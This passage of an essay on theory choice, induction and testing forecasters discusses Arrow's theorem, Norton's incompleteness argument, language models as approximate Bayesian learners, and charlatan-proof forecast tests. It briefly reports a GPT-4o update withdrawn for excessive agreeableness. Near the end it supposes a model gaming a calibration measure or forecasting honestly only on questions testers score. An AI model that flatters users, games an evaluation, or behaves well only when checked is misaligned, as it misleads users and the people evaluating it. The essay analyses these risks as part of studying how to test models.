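Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the possibility that there is no acceptable algorithm at all, which would mean Kuhn was too optimistic. He treated each of Kuhn's values as a voter that ranks the theories. Combining these rankings into one is then the same mathematical problem as combining the votes in an election.

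Here is how three values might rank three theories:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose we rank one theory above another if it does better on most of the values. If A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so no theory is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same pattern among voters.

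One could instead give each theory two points for coming first on a value and one point for coming second. All three theories then score 3. If new data show that C is more accurate than B, though still less accurate than A, then A stays at 3, B falls to 2 and C rises to 4. A now ranks above B, even though A and B compare on every value just as they did before.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule has some such defect. Applied to theories, his conditions are:

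- The rule produces an overall ranking, without cycles, however the theories rank on each value.
- If one theory does better than another on every value, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each value.
- No single value is a dictator, meaning one on which doing better always guarantees a higher place overall.

If there are three or more theories, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all four conditions. Majority voting violates the first condition and the points system violates the third.

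Some empiricists might willingly break the fourth condition by making accuracy the dictator and using the other values only to settle ties. Okasha objects that real data contain errors. For example, a sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every one of ten noisy measurements, but it will probably predict the next measurement worse than a simple curve that misses them all slightly.

Arrow's conditions can all be met when there are only two theories, and Kuhn's examples mostly involve two. But many scientific choices involve more. If two quantities are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

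### More information than a ranking

The best way around Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking by simplicity shows that theory A is simpler than theory B, but not by how much. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Okasha showed that Arrow's conditions no longer rule out every method if we can measure how well theories do on each value and make some comparisons between values.

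Statisticians already use methods of this kind. The Akaike criterion, for example, scores a curve by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters from the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the data. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three. If their log-likelihoods are −20 and −19.5, the line scores −22 and the parabola −22.5, so the line has the higher score. If the parabola's log-likelihood is −18 instead, it scores −21 and ranks above the line. In both cases the line is simpler and the parabola fits better, so the result changes only because the difference in fit is larger. Arrow's result does not apply to Bayes's theorem either, because the theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence given the theory, and so uses more than the order of these numbers.

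The values need not share a unit. Suppose that scope and accuracy each have a natural zero, and that theory A has 10 per cent less scope than theory B but is 15 per cent more accurate. A rule that multiplies the two scores favours A, because 0.9 × 1.15 is about 1.04. A rule that squares the score for scope before multiplying favours B, because 0.81 × 1.15 is about 0.93. Both rules satisfy Arrow's conditions. As Okasha says, avoiding Arrow's problem seems to bring back Kuhn's, because there are many acceptable algorithms and no obvious way to choose between them.

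It is also doubtful that anyone can measure fruitfulness in this way. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists can rarely make the comparisons Okasha needs. Okasha (2015) replied in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that he had claimed only that they sometimes can.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, suggests using grades such as "good" and "fair" instead of precise measurements. Infinitely many rules then meet a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. He favours one that compares theories by their middle grade, because a single mistaken grade has limited influence on it. He imagines an astronomer in about 1600 who grades the two systems like this:

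| Value | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

The middle grade is "good" for both, so the rule compares the remaining grades. Ptolemy's are closer together, which breaks the tie in his favour. But if the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. The method gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the weights, but Kuhn argued that reasonable scientists choose different ones. The method also assumes that a "good" for simplicity is worth as much as a "good" for consistency, which is a judgement about how the values compare.

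### Fewer cases

Michael Morreau, another philosopher, questioned whether a rule for choosing theories has to handle every possible set of rankings. New data can change which of two theories is more accurate, but not which is simpler, because simplicity is a fact about the theories themselves and could not have been otherwise. A rule therefore never has to handle the reverse ranking by simplicity, and Arrow's first condition is too strong.

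Okasha accepted this criticism but pointed out that impossibility results can survive when some cases are excluded. He did not know whether one survived here. James Nguyen (2019) notes in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that a 2006 theorem already answers the question. If the ranking on one value is fixed, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

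These rules have a serious limitation. Okasha reports a result by the economist John Weymark that applies when there are two values, neither produces ties, and one has a fixed ranking. Among any three theories, the order of at least one pair then depends on only one of the values. For that pair, simplicity might make no difference, even if one theory is much simpler than the other. So Morreau's reply defeats the claim that no rule is possible, but the rules it allows are not very attractive unless they also use richer information.

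Seamus Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, also avoids Okasha's conclusion by taking a more nuanced view of what rationality requires. Requiring a complete ranking in every case does seem too strict. A scientist who cannot say which of two promising theories is better could reasonably keep working on both.

Kuhn saw an advantage in such disagreement. If scientists weigh the values differently, some of them will work on each promising theory, which spreads the risk of backing the wrong one. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* adds that scientists will still agree when one theory does best on every value, as Newton's physics did compared with Descartes's, because the weights then make no difference. An algorithm could give verdicts in these easy cases and none in the others, but the others include many of the choices that scientists find difficult.

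### Norton's material theory

The philosopher John Norton thinks that the search for a general rule of induction is a mistake. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject justify the inductions we make about it. In a 2003 paper he compared two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

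This fits Putnam's examples well. We can generalise from a sample of uranium because of facts about atoms, and we know what to expect of Ukuk because of facts about how people learn and forget languages. But Norton's view doesn't explain how to begin. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, and on his view those inductions needed support from other facts. A reasoner has to start with some beliefs that no earlier induction supports, or else allow beliefs to support one another.

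Norton (2021) also has a theorem, which *No Place to Stand* explains with the example of an art thief hiding in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. The police learn that the thief is in an East Coast port, which rules out Pittsburgh. How strongly does this support Boston?

A complete calculus of induction, in Norton's sense, would determine evidential support from the logical relations among the claims alone, with no outside judgement about what supports what. Boston, New York and Philadelphia stand in the same logical relations to the evidence, so the calculus must assign them equal support. If it uses probabilities, each city gets 1/3.

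If the police want to take into account how many hiding places each city has, they can replace "the thief is in Boston" with more specific possibilities, such as "the thief is in the first Boston hideout". The calculus must then treat all the specific possibilities alike, so the probability that the thief is in Boston depends on how finely the police have divided each city.

| Possibilities listed for Boston | For New York | For Philadelphia | Probability of Boston |
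|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

Some divisions reflect real differences between the cities, while others are pointless, such as dividing one apartment into its four corners. An accomplice at police headquarters could make Boston look almost certain, or almost impossible, by drawing up the right list. The calculus can't distinguish useful divisions from pointless ones, because it uses only logical relations, which are the same for both.

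Norton, in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (2019), generalises this beyond probability. He assumes that logical relations alone determine how strongly any claim supports another, that these strengths settle down as the divisions become finer, and that they do not jump suddenly. He proves that such a calculus is useless, because all its strengths of support approach the same value. Any useful calculus therefore needs outside information, such as which divisions to use.

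### Putting the outside knowledge in the prior

A Bayesian can reply that this outside information belongs in the prior. Suppose a chemist starts 95 per cent confident that all pure samples of any given element melt at the same temperature, but only 5 per cent confident that all waxes do. After melting one sample of each, the chemist will be about 95 per cent confident that all bismuth melts at 271°C and about 5 per cent confident that all wax melts at 91°C. The same calculus gives the right answer in both cases. A prior can likewise give more weight to green than to grue, or to the New York hideouts that would suit an art thief.

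Norton accepts that such a prior blocks his theorem but denies that this makes the calculus complete. He gives the example of a choice between 10 simple hypotheses and 100 complicated ones. If we give each group a total probability of 1/2, each simple hypothesis starts with 1/20 and each complicated one with 1/200. If we give all 110 the same probability, the simple ones have no advantage. Both priors are consistent with the rules of probability, so the preference for simplicity comes from whoever chooses the prior.

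He also argues that if any prior is allowed, the resulting probabilities mix evidence with opinion, because however much evidence there is, some prior is extreme enough to outweigh it. Requiring priors to be reasonable avoids this, but then there must be some basis for calling a prior reasonable. If that basis is earlier evidence, weighing it required an earlier prior.

Norton is right that this series has to start somewhere, but that is a serious problem only for someone who hoped, as Carnap did, to derive the strength of evidence from logic alone. Deductive logic also needs premises from outside, and nobody considers it a failure for that reason. The theorem rules out a calculus that begins with no assumptions about the world, but it allows a program that has such assumptions built in, just as people may be born with some of theirs.

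## What learned systems show about the question

In his 1988 essay, Putnam recalled a famous AI researcher saying that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program and pointed out that someone had to revise it for each new story. A current language model can answer questions about a newly written story without being revised.

Developers reached this point by the second of two strategies Putnam described, which was to build a device that learns background knowledge from people. He thought this strategy lacked an interesting idea of how such a device would learn.

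### Learning by predicting text

The idea that worked was to predict the next word. A language model is a neural network, a program that multiplies and adds numbers using billions of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the log loss, the measure used in the regret bound for Solomonoff's mixture. It repeats this over a vast collection of text, using the same procedure for recipes, court judgments and physics papers.

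Predicting text well often requires weighing evidence. If a police report describes a masked man at a broken window, knowing how such cases usually turn out helps predict the rest of the report. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues explain why training a network to predict text pushes it towards Bayesian updating in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026).

Suppose that half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a source that always produces 1. All the sequences from the second source begin with 11, but only a quarter of those from the coin do. So four-fifths of the sequences that begin with 11 come from the second source, and the next symbol is 1 in 90 per cent of them. Here is the average loss on that symbol for three possible predictions:

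| Probability the network gives to 1 | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 |

The best prediction is 0.9, which Bayes's theorem also gives if each source has a prior probability of 1/2. Nobody has to program the theorem into the network, because any other prediction has a higher average loss.

The prior here comes from how often each source appears in the training data, so a language model's prior reflects what people have written. To apply Goodman's solution to the grue puzzle, a program would need a record of how people have used words, and a large collection of text is close to being such a record.

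In-context learning is a network's ability to learn from examples in its input. The weights stay fixed during this learning, so any updating happens in the network's calculations. These calculations match Bayesian updating exactly only if the network can represent the best predictor, training finds it, and the new data resemble the training data.

Several experiments have tested learned systems on problems with a known Bayesian solution. Networks trained on sequences of coin tosses matched the exact Bayesian predictions, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. In a harder version, the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments. The networks' total loss over 256 tosses was within hundredths of a bit of the exact method's. They did worse when the changes followed a different pattern from the one in training, so they had also learned the prior of their training data.

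The match does not always hold outside the training range. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched an exact Bayesian method on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. They failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, though the exact method works at any length. Agreement with Bayes's theorem on one set of problems is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to apply the theorem in general.

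### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff's predictor

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols because some programs never finish. A network that learned this task perfectly would match a limited, computable version of Solomonoff's predictor.

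Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions for comparison, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a looser standard, calculated from the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat this standard, even though they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better. Transformers trained only on this data also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings of symbols. The researchers acknowledge they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal predictors.

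Most random programs produce dull output. Choosing instructions in a more structured way increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Human writing has the further advantage of being full of the patterns people want a model to learn. Solomonoff's theory doesn't specify those patterns.

Learning from text can produce a predictor that also works on pictures and sound. A good predictor can compress data, because a symbol it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Genewein and colleagues describe a test of Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 48 per cent of their original size, compared with 62 per cent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 21 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is much larger than the data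 it compressed, but they still measure how well it predicts.

An approximate predictor can do well on average and still fail on rare kinds of data. Suppose one training sequence in a thousand has an unusual beginning, and a network predicts perfectly except that it treats the 100 symbols after this beginning as coin tosses. Its average loss rises by at most 0.1 bits per sequence, but someone whose data always begin that way gets 100 useless predictions in a row. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that this problem is general. A predictor close to the ideal mixture has a small extra error on average, but its error in one environment can grow in inverse proportion to that environment's weight in the mixture. Giving a rare type of problem a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee for that type.

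### Departures from Bayesian reasoning

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further. They have people rate its answers, or they give it problems whose answers a program can check, and then adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can make the model more accurate than the text it learned from, but the argument about log loss no longer applies directly.

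Ratings can also teach a model to give too much weight to the user's opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user's opinion can be good evidence, for example when a plumber describes a leak. But a model that agrees with everyone will endorse opposite conclusions from the same facts.

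Another failure is that reordering examples can change a language model's predictions even when the order carries no information, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out. This rules out exact Bayesian updating, under which the reordering would make no difference. For example, Laplace's rule gives the next coin toss a 3/5 probability of being 1 after both 110 and 011. The model's total loss can still be close to a Bayesian's.

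A Bayesian also cannot expect her probabilities to drift in a known direction. After a single 1, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 2/3. This rises to 3/4 if the next symbol is 1 and falls to 1/2 if it is 0. Weighted by how likely each symbol is, these average 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the expected change is zero. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that leading language models systematically violated this requirement. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to stabilise their probabilities.

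Training can bring a model much closer to Bayesian behaviour on a particular task. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights with different departure times, durations, stops and prices, recommends one, and then learns which the user prefers. Each choice is inconclusive evidence that the user cares about, say, price more than duration. The researchers measured how often three versions of a small model, Gemma 2, agreed with a Bayesian program that works out the best recommendation.

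| Extra training on the flight task | Agreement with the Bayesian program |
|---|---|
| None | Near chance (33%) |
| On the users' true choices | 69% |
| On the Bayesian program's recommendations | 84% |

The last version had an advantage because the test compared it with the Bayesian program it had learned from. But learning from that program also makes sense, because after one or two rounds the recommendation that the evidence best supports will often be wrong. Training on true choices penalises a model for making that recommendation, even though no better one was available. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, so language models are not inevitably sensitive to order.

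### Choosing experiments and diagnosing patients

Scientists have to weigh inconclusive results when they decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested described an experiment, another AI system wrote and ran the code and reported the results, and the model then chose the next experiment. It could use up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip.

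Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the evidence that it did better is fairly strong, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale.

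The tasks were easier to judge than much real research because each had a clear, quickly calculated score. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not try this harder version, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better.

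The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the most successful experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, even though it was more efficient than the human standard overall.

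Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and chance variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average errors were about halfway between these two figures.

Carnap and Putnam both doubted that a machine could invent scientific theories, and TasteVal offers a little evidence on this. A model classified 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted and found none with a component new to the research literature. But the experts' solutions had no such component either. Most of them combined known methods, so the tasks may not have required anything more inventive.

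TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. An Anthropic test called TASTE comes closer to doing so. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a judge by how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers did. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these preferences only 77 per cent of the time, so a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. TasteVal avoids this difficulty by scoring the results of experiments instead of agreement with people.

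Medical diagnosis is closer to the policeman's problem. In June 2025 researchers at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary, asks for each further finding or test result, and decides when there is enough evidence to make a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's model o3 was right in 80 per cent of cases and ordered cheaper tests than experienced general doctors, who were right in 20 per cent on average.

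The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues or reference works and would normally refer such rare cases to a specialist. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The test is still good evidence that a program can gather and weigh incomplete findings, and much stronger models have appeared since.

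### The bearing on Putnam's arguments

A trained network running on a computer follows an algorithm, so these results are direct evidence on whether an algorithm can do plausible inference as well as good human reasoners. It now appears that one can when choosing experiments on well-defined problems. The evidence is weaker where nobody can score the outcome, and success in several fields doesn't prove that one algorithm can match people in all of them. The networks' departures from Bayes's theorem are a weak objection, since the order of evidence also affects human judgement.

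The results also undermine Putnam's 1988 fear that intelligence might consist of too many separate tricks to simulate. With training, nobody has to write the tricks down. The learning procedure is short and general, but it produces billions of weights, which may well contain an enormous number of special cases. So Putnam could be right that no short rule captures good judgement and still have been too pessimistic about building a machine that has it.

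He anticipated some of this. He mentioned that neural networks were attracting interest as a possible model of some mental processes, and he thought theorem proving might be possible without a master program. The success of language models also leaves open his question about how much of human intelligence is innate. They learn from far more words than any child hears, so a child may need much built-in knowledge that a model can do without.

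For any trained network, the construction in Putnam's 1963 proof still produces a computable pattern that the network never learns. If the network can take in only the last thousand symbols, the pattern must eventually repeat, though that could take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. But a network doesn't need to learn every computable pattern to match a doctor or a scientist.

### Looking for a rule in the weights

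A file of weights, together with the program that runs it, is an algorithm. A clerk could follow it with pencil and paper, although predicting a single word with Gemma 2's nine billion weights would take almost 300 years at one multiplication a second. So in one sense, developers have already written the rule down, but reading it would not help anyone decide whether it weighs evidence correctly. Putnam imagined a program that nobody understood, as long as the New York telephone book, and these weights would fill thousands of telephone books.

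Developers could describe the rule more briefly as "predict as a network would after this training on this text". This description is exact if they specify every detail, but it is no easier to assess. The network's record could give us good reason to trust it even if we don't know any principle it follows.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hope to extract a rule that is easier to understand. They have succeeded in a simple case, finding counts of heads and tails inside networks trained on coin tosses. There is also evidence that the middle layers of one chess-playing network represent future positions, which suggests that it looks ahead. Genewein and colleagues say that fully describing such internal algorithms remains an open challenge.

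In the flight experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues could estimate the model's beliefs about the user's preferences from the activity in its middle layers. Inserting a different belief there changed the model's recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the version trained on Bayesian recommendations to the version trained on true choices made the second version agree with the Bayesian program more often, though still less often than the first version did. This suggests that the model's beliefs are partly separate from how it uses them, although no single layer or position in the text accounted for the whole effect.

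However, the researchers knew what to look for because they could compare the model's beliefs with the Bayesian program's. Nobody has a correct set of beliefs to use for comparison in the case of the policeman or the diagnosing doctor. A faithful description of the network's rule could also be far too long for anyone to assess as a whole. If good judgement depends on a vast number of facts about burglars, diseases and uranium, the description must include them or a way to obtain them.

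The description would ideally divide into a short method for combining evidence and a long list of background beliefs. People could then study the method as they study Bayes's theorem, and check the beliefs one at a time. But the two may not be separate in a network, and the strength of a reason often depends on which other reasons are present. Checking each belief separately would miss mistakes about how reasons combine, such as counting the burglar alarm and the broken window as independent evidence.

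## Testing judgement by outcomes and by consistency

An outsider can test a language model's judgements, even though nobody can yet tell from its weights whether it weighs evidence well. If the model gives probabilities for future events, the outsider can compare them with what happens. If no outcome will settle the matter soon, the outsider can look for contradictions among the model's answers.

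### What a record can show

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and it stays dry. The forecast may still have been right, because a dry day follows three out of ten correct forecasts of 70 per cent. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 per cent.

A long record is more informative. If 100 independent forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain are all correct, it will almost always rain on between 56 and 84 of the days. If it rains on only 50, some of the forecasts were almost certainly too high. But a good record doesn't show that each forecast was right. If the true chance was 90 per cent on half the days and 50 per cent on the others, it would still rain on about 70 days.

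A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. The most common score for forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Here are four forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of them rainy:

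| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| 60% on 40 days (24 rainy), 10% on 60 days (6 rainy) | Yes | 0.15 |
| 100% on the same 40 days, 0% on the same 60 days | No | 0.22 |
| 50% every day | No | 0.25 |

The forecaster who gives the base rate of 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster in the third row separates wet days from dry ones as well as the forecaster in the second row, but scores slightly worse than the one who always gives the base rate.

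The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score if they report what they believe. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed in a 70 per cent chance would expect 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, and would do best by claiming to be certain.

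The term q(1 − q) is the part of the score that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. It is 0.25 for a fair coin but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5 per cent chance, so a low score may just reflect easy questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a forecaster who answers each question with the base rate for its category. The test uses 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's probability.

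EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that crowd forecasts were generally well calibrated in 12 subject areas, meaning that they matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

### How to pass a test without knowing anything

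Economists have asked whether a tester can distinguish an expert, who knows the true probabilities, from a charlatan, who knows only how the test works. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a charlatan can make calibrated forecasts whatever the outcomes.

The charlatan has to choose his forecasts partly at random. If he followed a fixed rule, it might rain exactly when he gave rain a chance of less than 50 per cent, as in Putnam's construction. A simplified version of a method that works allows only the forecasts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. Each day the charlatan checks the record of each forecast so far. If one has been accurate, or he has never used it, he uses it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0 can only be wrong by being too low, and a forecast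 of 100 per cent by being too high.

Suppose the pair is 40 and 50 per cent, with five more rainy days than there should be after forecasts of 40 per cent and five fewer after forecasts of 50 per cent. The charlatan tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, either the error at 40 per cent grows by 0.6 of a day or the error at 50 per cent shrinks by 0.5. If it stays dry, either the error at 40 per cent shrinks by 0.4 or the error at 50 per cent grows by 0.5. In both cases the expected increase and decrease almost cancel, so the errors stay small compared with the number of days. More closely spaced forecasts make them smaller still.

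In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem affects far more than calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and a real expert has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing it, whatever the true probabilities are, then a charlatan can use a random method to get essentially the same chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a version of the proof that treats the test as a game. The charlatan chooses a theory, which gives a probability of rain after every possible history, and nature chooses a sequence of weather. Both can choose at random, and the charlatan wins if his theory passes.

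1. Suppose that nature has to choose its random method first, and the charlatan finds out what it is. The method gives a probability to every sequence of weather, so it is itself a theory. If he announces that theory, he is in the position of a real expert and wins with a probability of at least 95 per cent.
2. So whatever random method nature uses, the charlatan has a reply that wins at least 95 per cent of the time.
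3. The minimax theorem implies that in a game like this it makes no difference who has to reveal their random method first. The charlatan therefore has a single random method that does as well against everything nature could do, or as nearly as he likes.

The proof doesn't show how to find the method, but finding it is sometimes easy. In an example from *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021), a forecaster passes if his theory gives the actual weather a higher probability than a benchmark does. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark treats each day as a fair coin toss, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has probability 1/1024. The charlatan picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero, and gives each of the others 1/1023. He fails only if the weather follows the sequence he ruled out, so his chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024.

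The theorem covers only tests that real experts would pass whatever the true probabilities were. A test that required a Brier score below 0.2 would fail most charlatans on most data, but it would also fail an expert who correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance.

### Ways to expose a charlatan

One remedy is to ask forecasters for a complete theory instead of only daily forecasts. Such a theory also gives probabilities after histories that never happened, such as the chance of rain today if yesterday had been dry. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) use these probabilities in a test that no charlatan can be sure of passing.

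Their tester lists infinitely many weather sequences in advance. For each one, the tester finds a date such that, under the forecaster's theory, the weather is extremely unlikely to match the sequence up to that date and then depart from it later. The theory fails if the weather keeps producing such near-matches at ever stricter levels of improbability. A true theory almost never fails, because the probabilities of these near-matches add up to almost nothing. But every theory the charlatan might draw at random has its near-matches around the same listed sequences, so there is always some weather that would refute practically all of them.

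This test needs endless data and the whole theory, meaning its forecast for every possible history. If there is a fixed deadline, Sandroni's proof applies even when the tester sees the whole theory. Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that even with endless data, a charlatan can pass if the tester sees only the daily forecasts. No person could write down all the forecasts in a whole theory, but a tester can run an AI model on as many invented histories as computing power allows.

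A tester may also know something about how the data arise. Suppose a bag holds 99 coins, whose chances of landing heads are 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 99 per cent. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the forecaster claims to know which coin it is. Enough tosses will reveal the coin, and a charlatan who has to name it before the tosses has only a 1 in 99 chance of being right.

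This works because the forecaster must commit to one coin. If the tester also accepts theories that assign probabilities to different coins and update them after each toss, as Laplace's rule does, the charlatan can again pass any finite test that real experts would pass. Sandroni and Shmaya prove this for theories in which the order of the tosses doesn't matter, but they also construct a test for such theories that works with endless data.

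Pomatto shows when knowledge of this kind is enough to expose charlatans. A Bayesian who is unsure which of the permitted laws is true spreads her prior over them. The knowledge is enough if, for some such prior, her predictions are far enough from those of every permitted law. The best test then passes a forecaster only if he made the data more probable than she did. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, Laplace's rule can supply the Bayesian's predictions. If 70 of 100 tosses are heads, a forecaster who said 70 per cent throughout passes, because he made that sequence about nine times as probable as Laplace's rule did. A forecaster who said 50 per cent throughout fails, because he made it over 400 times less probable than Laplace's rule did.

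Comparing two experts also helps expose a charlatan if at least one of them is real, because the charlatan can't plan for the comparison without knowing what the real expert will say. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) replaces the other expert with the tester's own Bayesian forecasts. To pass, an expert must eventually assign the data a higher probability than the tester did, and must also keep giving forecasts that differ enough from the tester's. Without the second requirement, a charlatan could gamble until luck put him ahead and then copy the tester forever. The test can fail a real expert, but only when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without one.

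Faking can also take too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, treat the weather record as a string of 0s and 1s that may spell out a whole number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails their test only if the record contains a correct factorisation and, after seeing the number, he gave its factors a probability below some limit, such as 1 per cent. A real expert rarely fails, because events with a true probability below 1 per cent rarely happen. To be sure of passing on every record, a charlatan would have to give the right factors a probability of at least 1 per cent for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing random continuations of the record from his forecasts, since on average at least one in a hundred would contain the right factors, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor very large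 numbers.

This shows that no fast method for faking works against every test, assuming that factoring is hard. It doesn't make the usual tests safer, because real weather doesn't encode prime factors and calibration is still easy to fake.

All these tests define an expert as someone who already knows the probabilities. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead consider experts who can find things out. Suppose a treatment works for either three-quarters or one-quarter of patients, and an expert can run a pilot study that correctly identifies which three-quarters of the time. The tester offers $45 to anyone who will name the less likely result for the next patient and pay $100 if it happens. A charlatan who considers both results equally likely expects to lose $5. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, which cuts the chance of paying to 37.5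 per cent, and so expects to gain $7.50 minus the cost of the study. A charlatan who is confident for no good reason may still accept the offer, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan while attracting every expert.

### Models trained to pass

A model trained to score well on some measure may be in the same position as Foster and Vohra's charlatan, depending on the measure. If developers rewarded only calibration, the model could do well by giving base rates or, like the charlatan, by choosing forecasts that offset its past errors. It would then also pass a calibration test on new questions without having learned anything about them.

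Training on a proper scoring rule, by contrast, gives a forecaster an incentive to report its true belief, and more informed beliefs earn better scores, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. No method can guarantee a good Brier score on every sequence, because nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. If a model scores much better than a forecast of the base rate on thousands of events that happened after its training, it almost certainly has some information about them.

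However, the model may have copied that information. A model that repeats a market price will score well without any judgement of its own, so Stewart's requirement to differ from the tester matters in practice. A record also covers only the questions that someone scored. Skill at predicting next month's interest rates is weak evidence of skill at predicting the effects of a law over twenty years. If a model could tell which questions testers would score, it could also forecast honestly only on those.

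### AI forecasters in 2026

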